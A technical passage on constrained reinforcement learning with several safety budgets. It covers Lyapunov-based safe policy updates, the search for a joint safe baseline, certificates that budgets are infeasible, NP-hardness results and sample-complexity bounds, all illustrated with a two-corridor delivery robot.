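In each row, any permitted p₁ can be combined with any permitted p₂. Choosing the largest value in both corridors gives exactly 0.6 expected collisions, and choosing the smallest in both uses exactly 5 units of energy. The baseline takes 4.5 minutes, so every division allows some improvement.

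### Safety and improvement

The permitted set always contains the baseline. By the definition of Lᵢ, following π_B for one step from x gives

Σₐ π_B(a|x) [ dᵢ(x, a) + Σ P(x′|x, a) Lᵢ(x′) ] = Lᵢ(x) − εᵢ(x) ≤ Lᵢ(x).

This holds at every state and for every cost, so the baseline π_B satisfies all the conditions at once. If every allowance at x is positive, the baseline satisfies each condition there strictly, so any small enough change to its action probabilities at x is also permitted.

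Every permitted policy meets every budget. The 2018 safety proof applies one cost's condition repeatedly along a run, which yields Dᵢ(π) ≤ Lᵢ(x₀) ≤ dᵢ₀. It doesn't involve the other costs, so we can repeat it for each i. The guarantees are therefore also separate. If the Lyapunov function for energy is wrong, a permitted policy may exceed the energy budget but will still meet the collision budget.

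Policy iteration also never worsens the task cost when there are several constraints. The single-cost argument still holds because it requires only that the current policy be permitted, and it is, since it is the baseline for the update. The new policy meets every budget, so it can serve as the baseline for all the constraints in the next update.

The convergence result also holds with several costs. It depends on the regularisers making the solutions to the allowance program and the policy update unique. Each cost now has its own allowance program, and the policy update's feasible set is still convex because it is an intersection of convex sets. The solutions therefore remain unique.

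These guarantees assume exact values. If an agent estimates its costs with critics, its baseline may fail the estimated conditions, and then an update that meets them may not exist.

### Why the costs need a common baseline

Building each Lᵢ from a different baseline preserves the safety proof, which relies only on the new policy satisfying each condition and on each Lᵢ(x₀) staying within its budget. These baselines are also easier to find, because each has to meet only one budget instead of all of them. However, there may no longer be any policy that satisfies all the conditions.

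For example, suppose the robot's collision function comes from detouring twice, which has 0.2 expected collisions, and its energy function comes from going direct twice, which uses 2 units. The relaxed budgets then leave slacks of 0.4 collisions and 3 units of energy. If both slacks go entirely to corridor 1, the collision condition requires the robot always to detour in corridor 2, while the energy condition requires it always to go direct there. The permitted set is therefore empty, even though the coin-tossing policy meets both budgets. The linear program allows this division because every full division of the robot's slack gives the same sum of allowances.

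Dividing both slacks evenly avoids the conflict. In each corridor, the collision condition then limits the probability of going direct to at most 0.67, and the energy condition requires it to be at least 0.25. Any policy within these limits meets both budgets and can serve as a joint baseline. Separate baselines can therefore lead to a joint one, but confirming this requires checking the conditions at every state.

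The method also cannot use a common baseline that exceeds any of the budgets. Any Lyapunov function built from a baseline is at least as large as the baseline's expected cost. If that cost is above dᵢ₀ at the initial state, Lᵢ(x₀) is too, so no valid Lyapunov function exists for that cost. With two detours as the baseline, the robot stays well within its collision budget but uses 6 units of energy, one more than its energy budget, so the method cannot start.

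### Finding a joint baseline

The starting policy is usually the one that minimises the safety cost, but when there are several costs, generally no single policy minimises them all. The robot minimises collisions by taking two detours and minimises energy use by going direct twice. Even under the relaxed budgets, each of these policies exceeds the budget for the other cost.

One replacement is to minimise the worst relative overspend, the largest of the ratios Dᵢ(π)/dᵢ₀. If all budgets are positive and the environment is known, the linear program over occupancy measures can do this with one extra unknown z:

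minimise z subject to Σ ρ(x, a) dᵢ(x, a) ≤ z dᵢ₀ for every i, and the flow conditions on ρ.

If the smallest z is at most 1, the solution is a joint baseline. If it is above 1, no policy meets all the budgets. For the robot, the two ratios are

(0.2 + 0.3q)/0.6 and (6 − 2q)/5.

They are equal at q = 26/27, or about 0.96, where both are about 0.81. A robot that starts there has 19 per cent of each budget left. However, the program does not take the task into account, so it gives the same value to a policy that almost always goes direct in corridor 1 and never in corridor 2, which takes 3.1 minutes, and to one that does the reverse, which takes 6.0 minutes.

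A planner that can solve this program could instead solve the original one and obtain an optimal policy. With several costs, dynamic programming can no longer find a starting policy with less computation, because it can minimise one expected total but not the larger of two. It can still minimise a weighted sum of the ratios, as can an ordinary learning algorithm. If the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, the duality of linear programs implies that the smallest z equals the highest value this minimum can take over all choices of weights. An algorithm can therefore search for this value by repeatedly raising the weight on whichever cost is furthest over its budget.

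The last policy in such a search may still be unsuitable. For the robot, the critical weight on collisions is 4/9. The best policy takes the direct route twice if the weight is lower and takes two detours if it is higher. At exactly 4/9, all policies tie. The search therefore has to average the occupancy measures of the policies it finds.

Another option is to use the Lyapunov method to bring in the budgets one at a time. The agent starts with a policy that meets the first budget, then temporarily treats the second safety cost as its objective. Safe policy iteration lowers that cost or leaves it unchanged, while still meeting the first budget. Once the second cost is within its budget, the agent adds it to the constraints and turns to the third.

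Starting from two detours, the robot would have 0.4 collisions of slack. If this is divided evenly, the robot may go direct with probability up to 2/3 in each corridor. At that maximum, its energy use falls from 6 units to 3.3, but it uses up the whole collision budget. Chow and colleagues suggest partial updates, which mix the old and new policies, to make learning more stable. Such a mixture is also permitted because the permitted set is convex. Moving three-quarters of the way to the new policy gives the coin-tossing policy, which has slack in both budgets. This approach can fail in harder problems, because safe policy iteration may get stuck before the second cost falls below its budget, even if a joint baseline exists.

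Finding a safe initial policy is difficult even with one cost. Jeddi and colleagues note that in many complex tasks nobody knows a feasible policy in advance, which limits the use of safe DQN. They train an ensemble of neural networks to estimate the probability of a constraint violation, and the agent chooses the safest action according to these estimates. This can help an agent that has no safe initial policy, but it relies on predictions and doesn't prove that the agent will meet the constraint. Kushwaha and Biron list the dependence on a known safe policy as an open problem in the field.

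### When the permitted set contains an optimal policy

The 2018 optimality result requires the baseline to be close to an optimal policy π*. With several costs, π* is a policy that minimises the task cost subject to all the budgets. Dᵢ,max and D̄ᵢ are the largest single-step charge and the largest possible expected total for cost i, and T is again the maximum length of a run. Applying Assumption 1 to every cost gives two limits for each i on the total variation distance between π_B and π*, which must hold at every state:

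distance ≤ slackᵢ / (2 T² Dᵢ,max)

distance ≤ (T Dᵢ,max − D̄ᵢ) / ( 2T (T Dᵢ,max + D̄ᵢ) ).

The smallest of these 2m limits determines how far the baseline may be from the optimum. The limits do not depend on the units of the costs, so we can compare a limit for collisions directly with one for energy.

Under this assumption, the optimality proof applies to each cost. Chow and colleagues' proof that π* satisfies the condition for d relies on π* meeting the budget, but not on it minimising the task cost. We can therefore use the same π* for every i, and it satisfies all m conditions. Dynamic programming over the permitted action probabilities then finds an optimal policy, as before.

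If even one budget is fully spent, the first limit is zero for that cost, which rules out every baseline except π* itself, however much slack the other budgets have.

The second limit is zero, however much slack there is, when some policy can incur the largest possible charge at every step of a run of maximum length. This happens with the two-corridor robot even when collisions are its only cost. A run has T = 2 steps, and going direct incurs the largest charge, 0.4 expected collisions, at each step, for a total of 0.8. The same is true of energy, because each detour uses 3 units, the largest charge, and two use 6.

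Costs that accumulate steadily, such as fuel, cause the same problem. On the 25-by-25 grid, the allowed distance was at most 1 in 16,000 with obstacles alone. Adding a fuel budget of any size reduces it practically to zero, because a vehicle that avoids its goal can burn almost 200 units of fuel in 200 steps.

Part of this is an artefact of the bound. T only has to be an upper bound on the length of a run, so we may replace the robot's 2 with 3. For the coin-tossing baseline, with 0.1 collisions and 1 unit of energy as slack, the second limit is then 0.033 for both costs, and the slack limits are 0.014 for collisions and 0.019 for energy. The baseline's probability of going direct may therefore differ from the optimal one by at most 0.014 in each corridor. Under the relaxed budgets, the optimal policy goes direct always in corridor 1 and a third of the time in corridor 2, so the baseline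 actually differs from it by 0.5 and 0.17.

Discounting leads to similar limits. In the version that Chow and colleagues gave in 2019, 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of T, so the slack limit for cost i becomes

distance ≤ (1 − γ)² slackᵢ / (2 Dᵢ,max).

With γ = 0.99, a slack of 5 and a largest charge of 1, this is 1 in 4,000.

The assumption is sufficient but not necessary, so a baseline that fails it may still have an optimal policy in its permitted set. In the earlier example with only a collision budget, the robot could reach its fastest acceptable policy in one update when the whole allowance went to corridor 1, although the allowed distance there is zero. The theorem guarantees nothing when the assumption fails, which happens more often with extra budgets.

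Keeping the safety guarantee with several budgets would be harder in the method of Satija and colleagues than in the Lyapunov method, because each update must stay within a distance proportional to the slack. If that limit had to hold for every budget, the tightest limit would apply, and updates would have to stop once any budget was used up. In the Lyapunov method, using up a budget removes the allowances for that cost, but the agent may still make large changes that do not increase it.

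### The size of each update

Extra budgets add little computation when the environment is known. With m costs, the policy update at a state is a linear program whose unknowns are the probabilities of the |A| actions. It has |A| + 1 + m constraints, of which |A| keep the probabilities non-negative, one makes them sum to 1, and m are Lyapunov conditions, one for each cost. For a vehicle with four possible moves, a second budget raises the number of constraints from six to seven. A solution at a corner of the permitted set mixes at most m + 1 actions.

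The method also has to compute m expected safety costs instead of one. These computations use the same baseline transition probabilities and differ only in the safety cost assigned at each step. A learning agent needs a separate critic for each safety cost. Safe DQN and safe DPI have three critics when there is one safety cost. With m safety costs they would have m + 2, because all the safety costs share the critic for the remaining length of the run.

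### A published method with several Lyapunov functions

Meng and colleagues designed TRIDENT for teams of agents, such as drones that relay data and have to save energy and keep apart. For each safety cost, the method learns a function Lᵢ, which is the expected future cost under the current policies plus a small constant. Its stated condition, with α between 0 and 1, is

E[ Lᵢ(x′) ] − Lᵢ(x) ≤ −α ( Lᵢ(x) − dᵢ₀ ).

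When Lᵢ is above the budget, it must fall in expectation by at least a fraction α of the excess. Unlike the 2018 condition, this condition leaves out the current step's cost, so by itself it cannot keep the total cost within budget. For the coin-tossing robot, it allows the direct route in both corridors, which leads to 0.8 expected collisions against a budget of 0.6. The robot reaches the same next state whichever route it takes, so the extra collisions along the way do not affect the condition.

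The algorithm enforces a different constraint, which does include the current charge. For each cost, the predicted change must stay within the slack on average over the states that the current policies visit, so each cost has one condition instead of one at every state. A further limit keeps the new policies close to the current ones.

If the current policies meet every budget, they satisfy these constraints themselves, so an update exists for the same reason as in the Lyapunov construction. Otherwise, there may be no nearby solution, and TRIDENT takes a recovery step that reduces the costs currently over budget without constraining the others. A robot that reduced its energy use this way would take the direct route more often and have more collisions.

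Meng and colleagues assume that some policy keeps every cost strictly below its budget. They then prove that the excess over each budget, summed over K updates, grows no faster than √K. The average excess per update therefore tends to zero, but individual policies may still exceed a budget. The Lyapunov construction with exact values prevents this for every policy.

In Meng and colleagues' drone simulations, averaged over 10 runs, TRIDENT's two violation rates were 0.8 and 0.6 per cent, compared with 3.1 and 2.8 per cent for MACPO, an earlier constrained method for teams. When they replaced the Lyapunov part with a Lagrangian penalty, the sum of TRIDENT's two rates rose from 1.4 to 8.3 per cent. This result supports constraining each update instead of relying on penalties, but it does not test separate limits at every state, because TRIDENT enforces its limits only on average.

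## When can no policy meet all the budgets?

For some sets of budgets, every policy has at least one expected cost over its limit. Whether the budgets can all be met depends on the environment, the safety costs and the budgets themselves, not on the algorithm. If they can't, the Lyapunov method has no joint baseline to start from. An algorithm may also get stuck and miss an acceptable policy, so its failure to find one doesn't prove that the budgets are impossible. A proof has to show that every policy exceeds at least one budget.

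For the delivery robot, a small cut in the collision budget can leave no policy that meets both budgets. If the robot makes q direct passages on average, it has 0.2 + 0.3q expected collisions and uses 6 − 2q units of energy. An energy budget of 4 requires q to be at least 1. With a collision budget of 0.65, any q from 1 to 1.5 meets both budgets. With a budget of 0.5, only q = 1 does. A budget of 0.4 requires q to be at most 0.67, so no policy meets both.

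Each budget is easy to meet by itself. Two detours cause 0.2 expected collisions, half of the tightest collision budget, and two direct passages use 2 units of energy, half of the energy budget. Testing the budgets separately would therefore reveal no problem.

### A certificate of impossibility

There is a short proof that budgets of 0.4 and 4 are impossible. Multiply the robot's expected collisions by 20 and its energy use by 3, then add the results:

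20 (0.2 + 0.3q) + 3 (6 − 2q) = 22.

The q terms cancel, so every policy scores 22. A policy that met both budgets would score at most 20 × 0.4 + 3 × 4 = 20, so no policy meets both. The two weights are a certificate of this, which anyone can check without searching through the policies.

Although a weighted sum is a poor replacement for separate budgets, it can prove that they conflict even if the weights aren't exact. Any weighting that counts a collision as more than 5 and less than 10 units of energy is enough. At 8 units per collision, for example, the lowest score of any policy is 7.6, but the budgets allow at most 7.2.

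Such a certificate exists whenever the budgets are impossible. This follows from Farkas' lemma, a basic result about linear inequalities: if a system of them has no solution, some weighted combination of them is a contradiction. In the linear program over occupancy measures, the combination consists of a weight yᵢ ≥ 0 for each budget and a number v(x) for each state, with v = 0 at the terminal state. They must satisfy two conditions:

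v(x) ≤ Σᵢ yᵢ dᵢ(x, a) + Σ P(x′|x, a) v(x′) for every non-terminal state x and action a,

v(x₀) > Σᵢ yᵢ dᵢ₀.

When these conditions hold, no policy can meet all the budgets. Applying the first condition repeatedly along a run, as in the Lyapunov safety proof, gives v(x₀) ≤ Σ yᵢ Dᵢ(π) for any policy π. If π met every budget, the right side would be at most Σ yᵢ dᵢ₀, which contradicts the second condition.

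In either corridor, the robot scores 20 × 0.4 + 3 × 1 = 11 by going direct and 20 × 0.1 + 3 × 3 = 11 by taking the detour, so v is 11 at the entrance to corridor 2 and 22 at the start. For the vehicle on the 25-by-25 grid, checking a certificate would mean checking about 2,500 inequalities, one for each combination of cell and move. The function v is a lower bound on the weighted harm that every policy must cause, which makes it a counterpart to the Lyapunov function L, an upper bound on the harm that permitted policies can cause.

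If the lowest ratio found by the linear program for a joint baseline is above 1, no policy can meet all the budgets, and the solution of the dual problem gives the weights that prove it. With budgets of 0.4 and 4, the lowest ratio is 22/20 = 1.1, so both budgets would have to rise by 10 per cent before any policy could meet them.

Checking budgets in pairs can miss a conflict among three or more. Suppose an agent must take one of three routes, each causing one unit of a different harm, and each harm has a budget of 0.3. The agent can meet any two budgets by always taking the route that causes the third harm. But the three expected harms always add up to 1, while the budgets add up to 0.9, so weights of 1, 1 and 1 are a certificate that no policy meets all three. With m such routes and budgets slightly below 1/m, the agent can meet any m − 1 of the budgets but never all m.

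An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities can't easily produce a certificate. It could train a policy to minimise the weighted sum and compare the result with the weighted budgets. But if the sum is still too high, a better-trained policy might bring it down. The inequalities for v rule out that possibility, but checking them requires the transition probabilities.

### Why randomising matters

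Sometimes only a randomised policy can meet all the budgets, as in the earlier robot example. With limits of 0.6 expected collisions and 3.5 units of energy, q has to be between 1.25 and 1.33, but a deterministic policy can only have q equal to 0, 1 or 2.

No weighted sum can prove that no deterministic policy meets these budgets. If every deterministic policy had a weighted sum above that of the budgets, every mixture of them would too, yet some mixtures meet both budgets. Here we can check all four deterministic policies instead, but with 30 corridors in a row there would be more than a billion to check.

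Designers may still have reasons to avoid randomness. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random, and argues that deterministic policies are more predictable and easier to implement. But requiring a deterministic policy can make it much harder to find out whether all the budgets can be met.

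### When finding any acceptable policy is hard

An algorithm is efficient, or "polynomial", if its running time is at most some fixed power of the size of the problem. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, so for average budgets and randomised policies, an efficient algorithm can find a policy that meets every budget or prove that none exists. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would also give efficient algorithms for a large class of well-known problems, none of which is known to have one.

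Feinberg (2000), in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles*, proved that finding an optimal deterministic policy for a discounted problem with constraints is NP-hard. The proof uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether a traveller can visit every town on a map exactly once and return to the start. Feinberg pointed out in the 1997 conference version that the constrained problem can be solved in polynomial time if randomised policies are allowed.

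With two budgets, the link to Hamiltonian cycles is easy to see. Let a courier move between n towns, with one fixed road out of each town and a discount factor of 1/2. One cost charges 1 for each step at the starting town, and the other charges 1 for each step anywhere else. The two discounted totals always add up to 2. If the courier returns to the start every k steps, the first total is

1 + 2⁻ᵏ + 2⁻²ᵏ + … = 1/(1 − 2⁻ᵏ).

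Since the courier can't pass through any other town twice before returning, k is at most n. If the budget for the starting town is 1/(1 − 2⁻ⁿ) and the other budget is 2 minus that amount, a courier who returns in fewer than n steps exceeds the first budget, and one who never returns exceeds the second. Only a tour of all n towns meets both, so finding an acceptable deterministic policy means finding a Hamiltonian cycle.

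With stricter kinds of budget, finding a policy that meets them can be hard even when randomised policies are allowed. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study anytime constraints, which require the accumulated cost to stay within its budget at every step of every possible run. They prove that with two or more such constraints, finding even one policy that satisfies them all is NP-hard.

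The proof uses the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Suppose a machine has two motors and a list of jobs, and each job adds a known amount of wear to the motor that does it. Each motor's wear budget is half the total. If the jobs cause 11, 7, 5, 4 and 3 units of wear, each motor may take 15. One motor can do the jobs of 11 and 4, and the other can do the rest. If the jobs cause 12, 7, 5, 4 and 2 units, the total is still 30, but no split gives each motor 15. For a long list of large numbers, nobody knows an efficient way to tell whether an equal split exists.

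Randomising doesn't help, because every run has to respect the budgets. McMahan and Zhu show that any randomised policy can be replaced by a deterministic one that does at least as well at the task and never accumulates more than the randomised policy's highest possible cost. At each point, the deterministic policy picks the most valuable action that the randomised policy might have taken.

If the two budgets apply only on average, the machine can toss a fair coin for each job to choose its motor, which gives each motor exactly 15 units of expected wear. But a deterministic policy in this example causes the same wear in every run, so its expected wear equals its actual wear. Finding an acceptable deterministic policy is therefore as hard under two average budgets as under two anytime budgets.

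The table follows the conditions in McMahan's 2024 paper and shows how hard it is to find any acceptable policy, regardless of how well it performs the task. A chance constraint limits the probability that a run's total cost exceeds a given amount.

| Kind of budget | Policies allowed | One budget | Two or more budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| On average | randomised | polynomial | polynomial |
| On average | deterministic only | polynomial | NP-hard |
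| At every step of every run | either | polynomial | NP-hard |
| Chance constraint | either | NP-hard | NP-hard |

To find out whether any policy can meet a single average or anytime budget, it is enough to check the policy with the lowest cost. With two budgets, there is generally no single policy that minimises both costs. Finding the best policy for the task is NP-hard even with a single budget of either kind, unless it is an average budget and the agent may randomise. For example, the problem with one anytime budget includes the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that stays below a weight limit.

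These are worst-case results, and they depend on costs with many digits. McMahan and Zhu give an exact algorithm that records the costs accumulated so far as part of the state. It runs in polynomial time if the number of constraints is fixed and the number of digits in the costs grows no faster than the logarithm of the problem's size. Even so, the exact method took around a minute with one constraint and a run of only 15 steps.

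### What the efficient approximations relax

Even an acceptable policy can be hard to find, so an efficient method for several constraints has to allow small violations. For anytime constraints, McMahan and Zhu round the cost of each step down to a multiple of ε/T, where T is the number of steps. Rounding leaves far fewer possible totals and lowers the total cost of a run by at most ε. The resulting policy does at least as well at the task as the best policy within the true budgets, but it may exceed each budget by up to ε. With an ε of 1, for example, the policy for the machine with jobs of 12, 7, 5, 4 and 2 may split the wear into 14 and 16.

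The algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of constraints is fixed and the largest single-step cost isn't too large. But each constraint adds a dimension to the table of accumulated costs. When all costs are positive, every extra constraint multiplies the bound on the running time by (T × largest single-step cost / ε)². For T = 100 steps and ε equal to the largest single-step cost, this factor is 10,000. In McMahan and Zhu's experiments, the approximation handled 100 steps in about two seconds, but with only one constraint.

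McMahan and Zhu show that tightening each budget by ε beforehand cancels the violation, so any policy found this way respects the true budgets. However, it is only guaranteed to do as well as the best policy for the tightened budgets, which may be much worse than the best policy for the true ones or may not exist. In the motor example, lowering each budget from 15 to 14.9 makes the problem impossible whatever the jobs are, because the wear still adds up to 30.

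McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, extends the approach to average budgets with deterministic policies, to chance constraints, and to mixtures of different kinds. For average budgets, the method gives each state its own budget b(x) for the harm still to come. When the agent picks an action, it also picks a budget for each possible next state, so that

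d(x, a) + Σ P(x′|x, a) b(x′) ≤ b(x).

This closely resembles the Lyapunov condition, except that a Lyapunov method calculates the limits from a baseline before searching for a better policy, while McMahan's planner chooses the limits and the actions together. The planner therefore needs no baseline, and a poor division of slack can't restrict its choice of policy. But choosing the limits is as hard as the knapsack problem, so the algorithm rounds them.

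The algorithm either finds a policy that is at least as good as the best one that meets every budget and exceeds each budget by at most ε, or correctly reports that no policy can meet them all. If it returns a policy that is slightly over budget, we still don't know whether any policy meets every budget. The algorithm's running time is polynomial for a fixed number of constraints, but each extra constraint multiplies the bound by T⁶|S|⁴(range of costs / ε)³, where T is the number of steps and |S| is the number of states. With 10 steps, 10 states and an ε of a tenth of the range, that factor is 10¹³, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest for now.

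McMahan also proves that the number of constraints has to be fixed, because if it grows as a power of the problem's size, finding a policy that exceeds each budget by at most ε is NP-hard for any ε. With one anytime or average budget, the 2024 algorithm stays strictly within the budget and loses only ε of the task value. McMahan notes that this guarantee can't extend to two or more such constraints, because finding any policy within the budgets is then hard.

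### Strict feasibility

For average budgets and randomised policies, computation is easy when the environment is known, but a learner only has estimates. It then matters whether an acceptable policy has any room to spare. A set of budgets is strictly feasible, or satisfies Slater's condition, if some policy keeps every cost strictly below its budget. Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025), in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, measure the room to spare by a number ζ (zeta). For budgets that are upper limits, it is

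ζ = max over policies π of minᵢ ( dᵢ₀ − Dᵢ(π) ).

The inner minimum is a policy's slack in its tightest budget, and ζ is the largest such slack any policy can achieve. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) describes ζ as a measure of the size of the feasible region. ζ depends on the units of the costs, so Buckley and colleagues assume that every cost is between 0 and 1.

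For the robot, we can divide collisions by 0.4 and energy by 3 so that the largest charge for each cost in any corridor is 1. The table gives ζ for an energy budget of 4 and several collision budgets.

| Collision budget | Values of q that meet both budgets | ζ | 1/ζ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 1 to 1.5 | 0.176 | 32 |
| 0.55 | 1 to 1.17 | 0.059 | 289 |
| 0.51 | 1 to 1.03 | 0.012 | 7,225 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | – |
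| 0.4 | none | −0.118 | – |

At 0.5, the budgets are feasible but not strictly feasible. Any increase in the risk of a detour would leave no acceptable policy, so a learner can't confirm from estimates alone that an acceptable policy exists. This case is also awkward for the Lyapunov method because every joint baseline uses up at least one budget.

Adding a budget can lower ζ but never raise it. The robot's ζ would be 0.67 with only the energy budget of 4, and 1.125 with only the collision budget of 0.65. With both budgets it is 0.176, because the policy that leaves the most room in one budget leaves none in the other.

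Methods that weight each safety cost with a multiplier also depend on ζ. In Buckley and colleagues' analysis, the upper bound on the optimal multipliers is proportional to 1/ζ. If no policy meets the budgets, the multipliers can grow without limit.

### How much data zero violation takes

Researchers measure the difficulty of learning by sample complexity, the number of observations an algorithm needs to return a good policy with high probability. Buckley and colleagues assume a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the learner chooses. They distinguish two goals. Under relaxed feasibility, the policy may be up to ε worse than optimal and may exceed each budget by up to ε. Strict feasibility allows the same loss in task performance but requires the policy to meet every budget.

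For a discounted problem with m constraints, |S| states and |A| actions, their bounds are, up to logarithmic factors,

relaxed: m |S| |A| / ( (1 − γ)³ ε² ),

strict: m³ |S| |A| / ( (1 − γ)⁵ ε² ζ² ).

With two budgets, γ = 0.99 and ζ = 5, the strict bound is 1,600 times the relaxed one. A factor of 4 comes from the number of constraints, and a factor of 400 comes from the horizon and ζ.

The factor 1/ζ² comes from the safety margin that the learner needs. Since it only has estimates of the costs, it tightens every budget by some amount Δ before it looks for a policy. We can bound how much this harms the task by mixing two policies. Suppose that at the start of each run the agent follows the policy with margin ζ with probability w, and otherwise follows the optimal policy. The mixture leaves at least wζ of every budget unspent, so w = Δ/ζ is enough to meet the tightened budgets. If rewards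 are between 0 and 1 per step, the mixture's task value is at most w/(1 − γ) below the optimum. To keep this loss below ε, the learner can set

Δ = (1 − γ) ζ ε.

It then has to estimate the costs to an accuracy of about Δ. Halving the error of an average takes four times as many samples, so the number of samples grows as 1/Δ², or 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²ε²). If small violations are allowed, an accuracy of about ε is enough. Zero violation therefore takes more samples by a factor of 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²), which is exactly the factor by which the two bounds differ when there is one constraint. Buckley and colleagues' algorithm uses one-twentieth of this Δ.

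The same tightening works for long-run averages. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) tightens a single constraint by εζ/32, and its sample complexity bound for zero violation is also proportional to 1/(ε²ζ²).

For one constraint, the dependence on ζ can't be improved. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Li and Yang (2026) study an agent that has no simulator and must learn from complete runs of T steps. The agent needs about |S||A|T³/ε² runs if small violations are allowed and about |S||A|T⁵/(ε²ζ²) if none are. The first bound matches the known minimum for learning without constraints, and the second matches the known minimum for constrained learning with a simulator. Their method assumes that the agent already knows a safe policy and its true cost, much as the Lyapunov method does. Liu and colleagues leave the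 case of several constraints to future work.

The effect that the number of constraints, m, must have on the amount of data needed is less clear. The factor m³ arises because Buckley and colleagues' proof has to cover every combination of multipliers on a grid, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with m. They suspect m³ is too high, because Bai and colleagues' earlier bound for zero violation grows only in proportion to m, though it depends more strongly on the horizon. When small violations are allowed, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues' earlier bound grows with log m, but also with the square of the number of states. These are all upper bounds, so they don't show that extra constraints must make learning this much slower.

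The effect through ζ may matter more. With only the robot's energy budget, 1/ζ² is 2.25. Adding the collision budget of 0.65 raises it to 32, about 14 times as much, and tightening that budget to 0.51 raises it to 7,225 without changing the number of constraints. A third budget that no reasonable policy would exceed leaves ζ unchanged.

Using the strict bound requires knowing ζ or a positive lower bound on it. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that ζ is hard to estimate. A joint baseline with known costs supplies a lower bound, which is its smallest slack across the budgets, but the algorithm needs more data when the bound is cautious. If the baseline's smallest slack is a tenth of ζ, the algorithm needs a hundred times as many samples as it would using ζ itself.

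The guarantee of zero violation also applies to an average. Buckley and colleagues' algorithm produces a list of policies and returns a mixture that picks one at random. The mixture meets the budgets, but individual policies on the list may exceed them.

None of these results helps a learner decide whether all the budgets can be met, because the strict bounds assume that ζ is positive. A learner can estimate ζ, but the estimate must be accurate enough to determine the sign. In the robot example, ζ is 0.012 when the collision budget is 0.51 and −0.012 when it is 0.49. The closer the budgets are to the boundary, the more data the learner needs to tell which side they are on.

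### When the budgets are unknown too

Sometimes the agent doesn't know the limits. Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, give the examples of an autonomous vehicle in a country with different traffic laws and a new drug whose safe dose nobody knows yet. In their model, the agent observes noisy samples of each limit as it acts. It averages the recent samples and calculates a margin of error inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations.

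The agent can then use either end of the error range, setting pessimistic budgets, the strictest consistent with the data, or optimistic budgets, the loosest. With high probability, every policy that meets the pessimistic budgets also meets the true ones, and every policy that meets the true ones also meets the optimistic ones.

Uncertainty about the budgets can therefore make a solvable problem look unsolvable. Suppose the robot's true collision budget is 0.55 and the estimate is also 0.55, with a margin of error of 0.1. With an energy budget of 4, many policies meet the optimistic collision limit of 0.65, but none meets the pessimistic limit of 0.45. The agent can't be sure that an acceptable policy exists until the margin of error falls below 0.05.

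Zuo and He avoid this case by assuming that some policy strictly meets the estimated budgets. This is a strong assumption for pessimistic budgets early in training. Before the agent has any observations, the margin of error is as large as the greatest possible total cost, so the pessimistic budgets may exclude every policy.

Under this assumption, they prove that the agent's total loss of reward and its total violation over K runs both grow no faster than about √K, the same rate as for known budgets, whether the agent uses pessimistic or optimistic budgets. In the bound on lost reward, the number of constraints is multiplied by a ratio that grows as the smallest margin shrinks, so each added constraint raises the bound more when that margin is small. The bound on violations covers only the signed total, so runs that stay under a budget can offset runs that exceed it.

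## Why can the limits at each state rule out good policies that meet every budget?

A budget limits a total, so a policy may cause more harm at one state if it causes less at another. The Lyapunov conditions limit each state separately. Any policy that satisfies them meets every budget, but they also rule out many other policies that would meet every budget, possibly including the best one. How much reward the agent loses depends on its baseline policy and on how the designer divides the slack among the states.

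### A baseline with no slack

Suppose the delivery robot's budgets are 0.5 expected collisions and 4 units of energy. Its baseline takes the detour in corridor 1 and goes direct in corridor 2, so p₁ = 0 and p₂ = 1. This uses up both budgets and takes 6 minutes. The opposite policy, with p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0, has the same expected collisions and energy use but takes 3 minutes.

With no slack, every allowance is zero. The Lyapunov conditions in corridor 1 are

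collisions: 0.1 + 0.3p₁ + 0.4 ≤ 0.5, so p₁ ≤ 0,

energy: 3 − 2p₁ + 1 ≤ 4, so p₁ ≥ 0,

and in corridor 2 they are

collisions: 0.1 + 0.3p₂ ≤ 0.4, so p₂ ≤ 1,

energy: 3 − 2p₂ ≤ 1, so p₂ ≥ 1.

Only the baseline satisfies all four conditions. The faster policy makes two changes that offset each other, but each change is checked as if the other did not happen. The collision condition in corridor 1 is checked as if the robot will still go direct in corridor 2, and the energy condition in corridor 2 is checked as if it has already taken the detour in corridor 1.

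Even without the energy budget, the method could not improve on the baseline here. The collision budget alone still requires p₁ = 0 but allows any p₂, and the fastest of these policies is the baseline. The designer could then restart the method from two detours, which take 7 minutes but leave 0.3 collisions of slack that the robot can use to go direct in corridor 1. With the energy budget, this restart is not allowed, because two detours use 6 units. Every policy that meets both budgets has p₁ + p₂ = 1 and leaves no slack, so as a baseline it permits no other policy. The method therefore returns the baseline it started with, which may take anywhere from 3 to 6 minutes.

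The exchange would be possible if allowances could be negative. Collision allowances of 0.3 in corridor 1 and −0.3 in corridor 2, with energy allowances of −2 and 2, would permit the three-minute policy. Each pair adds up to zero, so it fits within the slack. The safety proof still holds for any policy that satisfies the conditions, and the ideal auxiliary cost in Chow and colleagues' Lemma 1 can be negative too. But a baseline fails any condition with a negative allowance, so the method could no longer guarantee that each update has a solution. If both allowances in corridor 2 were negative, for example, the robot would have to go direct there both less often, to reduce collisions, and more often, to save energy. The designer would also have to know in advance which exchange is worth making.

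### A stall that one budget can cause

If the collision budget rises to 0.65 and the energy budget stays at 4, the same baseline has 0.15 collisions of slack and still no spare energy. A constant allowance gives each corridor 0.075 collisions, which lets the robot raise p₁ to 0.25. The allowance in corridor 2 goes unused because the robot already goes direct there every time. Each further update allocates half of the remaining slack to corridor 2.

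| Update | p₁ | p₂ | Collision slack left | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
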